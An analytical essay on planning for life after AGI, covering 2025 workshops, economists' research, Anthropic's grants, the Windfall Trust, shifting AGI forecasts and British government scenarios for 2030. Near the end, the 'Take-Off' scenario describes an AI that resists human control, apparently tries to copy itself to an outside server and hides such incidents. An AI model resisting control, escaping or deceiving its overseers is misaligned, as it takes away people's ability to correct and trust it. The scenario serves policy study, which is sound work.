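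The classic remedy is to restrain the competition, by forbidding anyone to create locusts or by limiting growth, reproduction and weapons. Carlsmith called this "scary stuff", because an authority strong enough to do it could become a tyranny or stop society from changing. He still concluded that the best futures probably need a good deal of such restraint. He was less sure that a locust world would be worthless, since locusts would need enough intelligence to build spaceships and might therefore be conscious. An audience member objected that a civilisation that had restrained itself would lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed, but guessed that there are no aliens within reach.

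His argument applies equally whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2100. He said he was interested in the very long term, and he traced the question to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group Bostrom founded in 2005.

### Whether competing states protect their citizens

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition affects states. Schaeffer (2025), who attended, summarized the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Over time, competition selects the institutions that compete well, even if people live badly under them. A technology that looks harmless can therefore make people worse off by giving an advantage to states that neglect them. If AI ran the factories, for example, a state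 that cut pensions to buy more chips might pull ahead, and its rivals would feel pressure to cut theirs. Schaeffer wasn't sure whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, spoke next and disagreed. Using evolutionary game theory, he argued that with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both keep protecting their citizens.

A simple repeated game with invented numbers shows one way the number of states could matter. Two states each gain 3 points a year if both protect their citizens and 1 point if neither does. If one stops protecting them first, it gains 4 points that year and the other gets nothing. But if the other then stops too, the first state gets 1 point a year from then on instead of 3, so stopping first benefits only a state that cares little about the future. With twenty states, it is harder to spot one that has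 stopped, and retaliation also hurts the states that kept protecting their citizens.

Patell's case could apply if only the United States and China are serious contenders. Davidson's optimism about coordination relies on a similarly small number of contenders. But two states may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists. In the game above, once both have stopped protecting their citizens, neither gains by being the first to resume.

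### Duvenaud's verdict

Other speakers offered partial remedies. Jacob Steinhardt, head of the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested filling the internet with examples of AI acting on good values so that future models would learn from them, by the same process that spread Sydney's persona to later models. Richard Ngo doubted that future beings would be even roughly equal in power, and looked for healthy relationships between unequals, such as parents and children.

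In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests are respected. He didn't think doom was certain, but the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones, partly because they would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the field was.

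This also explains why he wanted a workshop. He hoped it would show people that there was "basically no plan or positive vision out there", but worried that it would instead suggest that experts had the situation under control. *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, published by the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, which supported the event, mentions accelerating progress towards superintelligence but gives no date for AGI.

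### The San Diego workshop

The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December, during the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025), the organisers said they were assuming that AI "will eventually be transformative" and that people will be able to control or align advanced AI. They asked how a society could redistribute economic power in a politically stable way, what happens to culture when AI companions and AI art are more compelling than human companions and art, and how people can stay involved in government when machines do the work better.

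"Eventually" means that a participant could expect AGI in 2060 and still accept the programme. The second assumption rules out AI takeover, so the workshop's focus on structural threats reflects how the organisers defined the subject, not an argument that short timelines make takeover less important. Not all participants believed the second assumption. Some thought alignment was easy and wanted to work on the other problems, while others thought it was hard and hoped the discussion would persuade people to stop building AGI.

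Anna Yelizarova, who leads a charity, the Windfall Trust, spoke on what a universal basic income would involve, and one organiser was struck by how expensive a worldwide one would be. Paying eight billion people $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. A reader replied that this would be a small share of a much richer economy after AGI. That's true if the economy grows tenfold, but somebody has to set up the payments either before that growth or after it, when the people who need them have little leverage. An attendee complained that there was still little detailed discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it was nobody's job.

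### The economists

Academic economists were the clearest in saying that company forecasts had influenced them. On 18 and 19 September the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held a workshop at Stanford on "transformative AI". Erik Brynjolfsson opened it by asking economists to "suspend disbelief", assume that Amodei's country of geniuses exists, and work out what follows for their own subjects. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek for the resulting volume, begins with the prediction that AI could match people at virtually all cognitive work within a decade, and notes that company leaders speak of years.

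One example is Pascual Restrepo's paper *We Won't Be Missed*, which argues that wages will tend towards the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work. If a computer can do an hour of someone's work for $2, no employer has a reason to pay the person more. Labour's share of income then approaches zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Suppose all human workers together can do as much as a million computers. When the world has a million computers, people do half of the work, and when it has 99 million, they do 1%. People can still have jobs and wages, but their combined wages are a very small share of income in a much larger economy.

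Others found obstacles and dangers along the way:

- Ben Jones argued that experiments, regulators and slow adoption would limit how much unlimited intelligence could speed up innovation.
- Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre found that many American workers who are highly exposed to AI could adapt well, but that 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both exposed and badly placed to adapt.
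- Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet showed how AI that passes on information perfectly could leave nobody with a reason to produce it.
- Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would make control of the AI the main political question.

NBER rules forbid policy recommendations, so the volume contains frameworks for policy instead. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), the organisers' companion paper, sets out nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution, decision-making power and safety risks.

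Some of this work reached officials and executives. Anton Korinek spoke to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in April, and the bank published his talk as Korinek (2025), *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In December the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) launched a volume of essays whose contributors included Bostrom, Stiglitz and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar.

### Anthropic's grants and the Windfall Trust

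Anthropic (2025) announced its Economic Futures Program on 27 June. The company offered grants for research on AI's economic effects, planned meetings in Washington and London to present policy proposals, and promised more data on how customers use its AI. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* that the company planned 20 to 50 grants, which would cost at most $2.5 million in the first round. In 2026 the company announced a successor fund of $200 million, at least 80 times as much (Anthropic, *Economic Research*).

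Anthropic's stated reason for the program was that there were "already early signs of AI's impact on the workforce". It didn't mention its own forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. But the program followed Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. When Anthropic extended the program to Europe, it wrote that AI could compress decades of technological change into a few years.

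OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that same week that his company had "seen no evidence" of firms replacing entry-level workers wholesale. He and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei was describing the next five years and Lightcap the present. The program faced a related problem, because researchers can't learn much from today's employment figures about AI that doesn't exist yet. When Albergotti raised this with Anthropic's Sarah Heck, she replied that researchers could at least develop ways of studying the effects before they arrived.

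The Windfall Trust wants to give everyone a share of AI's profits. It grew out of the Windfall Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, but Yelizarova now doubts that a voluntary promise would be enough. In *The Missing Institution*, she points out that companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits and so never reach the threshold for sharing them. She considers other sources of money, including shares in AI companies, payments from firms that automate many jobs, and taxes.

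Yelizarova's model is a worldwide version of two existing funds. Alaska pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. People also have to understand what they own. When Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few people became enormously rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which Yelizarova attributes to public education and a more stable economy.

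She doesn't expect governments to build such a system in advance. Welfare states and the International Monetary Fund both came out of crises, and she wants a draft ready for the next one. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, a collection of proposals, says governments have no plan for large-scale job losses. The trust also had no fund from which to pay dividends.

### How politicians received AI 2027 and near AGI

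The *AI 2027* team wanted more people to take the prospect seriously. Lifland said in an April podcast, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, that society was not paying "nearly enough attention" to it. Within seven weeks of the scenario's publication, in an interview in Rome, Vice President JD Vance discussed reading it. The interview was published on 21 May as Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Douthat had published his interview with Kokotajlo six days earlier.

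Vance discussed whether America could pause if AI seemed to be escaping human control, and worried that China would carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, thought Vance's remarks on AI were "remarkably good". Another reader said the scenario had failed completely if its purpose was to make the White House take a pause seriously. A third thought that getting a Vice President to treat a pause as conceivable was an immense success for one piece of writing, since Washington had viewed every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade. The third reader has the better case about the attention the scenario won, but Vance didn't commit himself to any policy.

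At a June hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Under questioning, he later said that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told members that they were in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another of "humanity against time" to deal with superintelligence. He asked for classified tests of whether AI could escape control, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

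The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. None of the opening statements dealt with what people would live on if AI took their jobs. Speakers at the hearing mostly used short timelines to support arguments about China, misuse and loss of control. This is evidence against the idea that shorter timelines naturally direct attention to structural threats.

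A year later, there had still been little progress on policy. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School as saying that no country seemed to have "a thought-out plan" for AI's effects on the labour force.

### Other reasons for starting in 2025

Founders who cited near dates often gave other reasons too. Agrawal and his co-editors also pointed to chatbots that can reason and agents that can replace people in many professions, neither of which existed when the NBER published its first volume on AI in 2019. Brynjolfsson explained Stanford's December essays by saying that AI was advancing "faster than our ability to fully understand its economic impact", according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. People could notice this without a view on when AGI would arrive.

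Several projects also built on earlier work. The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, and Agrawal opened the 2025 workshop by reading from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's talk at that conference. A Sloan Foundation grant partly funded the workshop, and it appears to date from 2023, based on the grant number listed on NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025).

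The Windfall Trust is the most useful case, because its founders described the same project at two different times. *The Windfall Trust*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, the charity where the work began, says that the institute was already turning the project into a separate organisation in late 2024, and warns of widespread joblessness "within our lifetime". Yelizarova's later essay says that researchers at leading AI companies expect something close to a replacement for office workers "in the next few years", though she adds that the questions are urgent even if it is decades away. Shorter timelines can't have created the trust's concern, but they let its founders make a much more urgent case for it.

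## How forecasts lengthened in late 2025 and shortened again in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later between April 2025 and January 2026, while much of the work on life after AGI was starting. They moved them earlier again during 2026, and by November both thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. These reversals offer a rough test of whether short timelines drove the work on life after AGI, because if they did, longer timelines should have slowed it.

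### Later dates in 2025

The AI Futures Project has published a record of each change up to January 2026. It defines AGI as AI that equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly all mental work, a higher bar than matching skilled humans.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The timeline models behind *AI 2027* |
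| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario (Kokotajlo), early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |

The group released the finished model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. It models AI research in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the second, AI develops "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them, until it matches the company's best researcher. In the third, AI improves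 itself without human help, possibly until it reaches superintelligence.

The model still bases the date of the first stage on METR's time horizons. It extends their trend to the task length that an automated coder would need, then adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff, which delays the date, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward.

With middle settings, the April 2025 model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project traced the five years to these changes:

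| Change to the model | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| A shortage of computing power for experiments also limits progress | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly to do with time horizons | About 1 year |

Nearly all of the roughly five-year delay in the forecast came from correcting faults in the model, including some that critics had found. Only about seven months came from time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected.

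The repairs improved the reasoning behind the dates but did not make them much more reliable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable settings in the AI Futures Model and uses only eight in its own model. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

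Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* but take a year or two longer. This conflicted with the model's forecast, and he mostly trusted the model over his intuition. He still gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050.

### How newspapers reported the change

The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. They compared the old modal year, 2027, with a median or middle estimate from the new model.

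Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later. The change looks like about three and a half years if it is measured from the middle of 2027 to December 2030. Several newspapers also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although those dates came from Lifland's settings.

The group accepts that its old and new forecasts were tricky to compare because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. It had tried to prevent confusion with the subtitle of *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and with a note that Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the scenario in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was a modal year. Even so, one reader who admired the work called the new model "a 4 year delay" in a comment to AI Futures Project and lost some trust in the forecasters. Kokotajlo had to explain to another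 reader that his median had already been 2028 when the scenario came out.

### Impressive models and useful ones

Some of the best-known doubts about short timelines in 2025 were unrelated to this model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI was getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. He thought the obstacle was that AI systems can't learn on the job. A new employee told once that the finance director hates pie charts will remember it, but an AI system has to be told every time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly for the same reason.

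Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about AI's limits because researchers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. The two he took seriously were AI's inability to learn continually and its inability to learn from as little data as a person needs. But he thought AI might be able to automate AI research without either ability and then discover how to acquire both.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested part of Patel's claim by checking how well 421 people had forecast 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

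| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
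| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, as Patel's view would suggest. The revenue figure fits his view less well, because customers pay for what they find useful, and even this unusually bullish group expected only about half of what the companies earned. An out-of-date starting figure explains some, but not most, of the error.

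People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so a year of results wasn't enough to tell whose timeline was right. Two people can expect the same test scores next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

### Earlier dates in spring 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Both had thought time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its method and tested newer models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland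 shortened his to four and a half.

Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and decided that an automated coder needed an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at his new doubling rate. So perhaps a third of the change in his forecast came from his judgment about how good AI has to be, and the rest from how fast it was improving.

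Meanwhile, the group had also begun checking its dates by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. Time horizons kept pace with a typical run of the old model, but advanced at only two-thirds of the speed shown in the graph the group had mistakenly published.

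A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research speed had reached only 17% of the predicted pace, and that the 65% figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. A reply noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is decent evidence that the models are useful, but research speed matters most because the scenario's takeoff happens through AI speeding up AI research. If that effect is far behind schedule, data centres opening on time are weak evidence of when takeoff will begin.

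### The coding speed-up calculation

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on the measures used. The scenario takes 21 months to go from April 2025 to the start of 2027, when AI is close to automating coding. The same progress would take 28 months at 75% of that pace, ending around August 2027, and 35 months at 60%, ending in early 2028. The group thought its largest error had been expecting much more public attention to AI than there was. China had also not merged its AI companies into one national effort, as it does in the scenario.

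The August update also uses a trend that Kokotajlo had wished for in December, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. His estimates for a simple version were:

- AI currently doubles programmers' speed.
- The excess over normal speed doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times.

The excess matters because a speed of 1 means no help at all. At twice normal speed the excess is 1, and at 20 times it is 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, which at five months each comes to about 21 months:

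| Months after August 2026 | Excess | Coding speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 2 | 3 times |
| 10 | 4 | 5 times |
| 15 | 8 | 9 times |
| 20 | 16 | 17 times |
| 21 | 19 | 20 times |

That gives a date of May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32 times, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The starting speed-up matters more. METR had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but it thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 times moves the date to May 2029.

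The doubling time is harder to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The two surveys are hard to compare, however, because the first gives the median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second gives an average. The group lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower. With three and a half months, the automated coder would arrive around November 2027.

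One reader doubted that a speed-up of any size shows that a company could dismiss its programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the other 5% at their usual speed. Coding is then 20 times faster, but it would stop without the people. This seems to me a serious objection to treating 20 as a threshold. Before dismissing its programmers, a company would want to see AI finish whole projects alone.

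Forecasts based on time horizons and revenue gave much the same date as the one based on the coding speed-up, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the settings for all three. In August the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier forecasts were unclear on this, so they aren't exactly comparable with the newer ones.

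### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest change came in November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

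Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

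Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Taking 80% of the excess over 1 in METR's figure of 1.9 also gives about 1.7.) That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, much the same measure had been the furthest behind. Either AI's contribution had grown very quickly or the earlier estimates had been too low. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance in August of such a speed-up by November.

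Every member of the group now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company with such AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. The group's members also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI, in their demanding sense, before 2028. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

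They used several methods to reach 2027. Extending recent progress in research taste linearly gave July or September 2027, and extending staff's reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. The model's makers had considered such simulations very unlikely three months earlier. Several of the other methods also use data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent.

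The forecast also depends on METR's choice of data. If overall acceleration is 1.4 times and AI is again responsible for 80% of it, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.3 times, not 1.7.

The companies' own figures show fast growth from a low base. Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Redwood Research's timeline, derived from Anthropic's early-2027 forecast, had AI doing all of a company's research engineering by December 2026, but OpenAI's agents were still far from that in October.

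### Why other forecasts still say 2040 or 2050

Other people also shortened their forecasts in November. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expected it by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintained that AI's weak ability to learn holds it back in ordinary jobs. But he had changed his mind about AI research after watching how quickly AI improved in fields where a computer can check the answer.

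The forecasts of 2026 look wildly inconsistent until one reads what each is about:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
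| METR's simpler model, February | 99% of AI research and development automated | Around 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, June | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| The same institute's experts, June | The same | Median of 2050 |

A company could automate its AI research years before AI can replace a good therapist or trial lawyer. The institute's panel had to forecast when AI would master the last occupation. If AI beat the professionals in 99 occupations out of 100 by 2030 but took until 2045 to master the last, the right answer would be 2045. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks had already moved the date by decades. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. Its dates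 assume that the milestone arrives this century, and they would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't.

Definitions can't explain the whole gap. In one respect the panel's bar is lower than the one Lifland and Kokotajlo use, since AI has to beat a very good professional rather than match the very best. Much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

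Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, discussed this with Kokotajlo in late November. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either number was high enough for society to need a real plan. Their dates for full automation are more than a decade apart, but they disagree much less about what people should do now.

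In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He also complained that people had waited for METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. He has a point, because although the companies' interest in seeming close to AGI was a reason to wait for outside evidence, METR's evidence also came from inside one of those companies.

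### Whether longer forecasts slowed the work

Work on life after AGI does not appear to have shrunk while forecasts were lengthening. Economists met at Stanford in September 2025, and the second post-AGI workshop took place in December. By then, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2028 to about 2030. Google DeepMind was still recruiting for its post-AGI team in March 2026, and Anthropic went from small research grants to a $200 million fund during that year.

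This is evidence against a close link, in which each change in forecasts changes how much work people do, but weaker evidence against a looser one. Organisers book workshops months ahead, and many of them paid more attention to company leaders, whose dates had hardly moved, than to Kokotajlo. The change in forecasts was also small. Someone who once expected AGI in 2060, then in 2028, and now in 2030 still has most of the original reason to plan. Believing that AGI will probably come within about ten years might be enough for people to start the work.

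Longer timelines can encourage planning, because slow research has more time to produce results. The AI Futures Project kept working on the subject when its forecast dates for AGI were at their latest, spending much of early 2026 writing a new scenario about how governments might handle AGI well.

Late 2025 also helps show whether people were responding to forecasts or to AI progress, because the two usually move together but diverged for a few months. The main AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold during 2025, while Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their forecast dates later. Work on life after AGI kept growing, as one would expect if people were responding mainly to what AI could already do, though a few months and a handful of projects are too little evidence to be sure. The general public was responding to neither, judging by the 0.6% of Americans who named technology as the country's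 biggest problem.

When forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026, the most prominent reactions were about takeover. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on track to align a superhuman researcher. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. These reactions show that a very early date can draw attention away from life after AGI and back to whether people will keep control of AI at all. But the people who reacted this way had all worried about takeover for years, so their reactions don't show how an economist would respond to the same forecast. Mowshowitz advised distrusting both plans that need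 more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if AGI takes longer.

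## Plans for society after AGI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a few months after Kokotajlo and Lifland began shortening their forecasts again, two long documents described the years around AGI in more practical detail than the plans of 2025. British officials wrote one to help government departments test their policies. The AI Futures Project wrote the other, this time recommending what governments should do rather than predicting what would happen. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI also made proposals about work and income. None of these plans had led to a binding measure by early December.

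### The British government's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science on 15 June 2026, describes five possible versions of 2030. The office, which advises ministers, worked with the AI Security Institute and the department for science and technology. The report gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It also leaves out anything the British government might do in response, so that officials can add their own policies and consider what would change.

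The scenarios differ on six questions: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to the best models, how secure AI is, how much people use it, how many workers it replaces, and how far countries cooperate. "Security" covers whether AI does what its operators intend and how well defenders cope with criminals and hostile states that use AI. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5. The scale includes only outcomes that the office finds plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's.

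There are three trajectories for AI itself. In the first, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues, and AI matches most people at most of these tasks. In the third, progress accelerates sharply, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office defines AGI as human-level performance or better at most cognitive tasks, a less demanding standard than "nearly all", so the second trajectory already qualifies as AGI.

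| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century, and few people lose their jobs. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best. Firms adopt these models as fast as they adopted the early internet, and attackers use them too.

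The AI in Augmented Growth is also much the same as in Transformation Economy. It can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace people with AI. AI's ability alone therefore doesn't determine what happens to workers. The office also advises officials not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because AI could transform society well before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

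### Harms from obedient and from misaligned AI

In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply nearly all of the leading AI by 2030. Entry-level hiring has collapsed in many sectors, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often at lower wages. British unemployment reaches recession levels. People without wages buy less, and profits flow to AI companies abroad, so economic growth falls even though productivity is rising rapidly. The government collects less income tax and spends more on welfare.

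Apart from attacks by people who misuse AI, these harms are structural. The AI generally does what its operators intend. Managers still approve the most important decisions, but they override AI less and less. The office expects that even if the systems stay secure, people "will likely become increasingly disempowered" in the years to 2040. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument.

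Take-Off has similar job losses and adds a misaligned AI. The US government brings the country's leading AI companies into a partnership and at first keeps the best systems for itself. Its closest intelligence allies get limited access some months later, and the public gets access last. China nationalises its AI industry and is close behind. During training, the leading American system acquires goals that include resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the AI makes such incidents look isolated, and officials who fear losing the race dismiss the concerns. By 2030 the AI controls critical systems. Most of this also happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

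Some of the harms in Take-Off would happen even with perfectly obedient AI. Unemployment rises above recession levels, most of the gains go to people who own assets, Britain loses influence, and the American partnership holds extreme power. Misalignment causes the sabotage and deception, as well as the danger of extinction that the office raises for the 2030s. The two kinds of harm also worsen each other. People approve recommendations they barely understand, which gives the AI more freedom to pursue its own goals. A policy that kept officials competent to question AI could therefore help against both.

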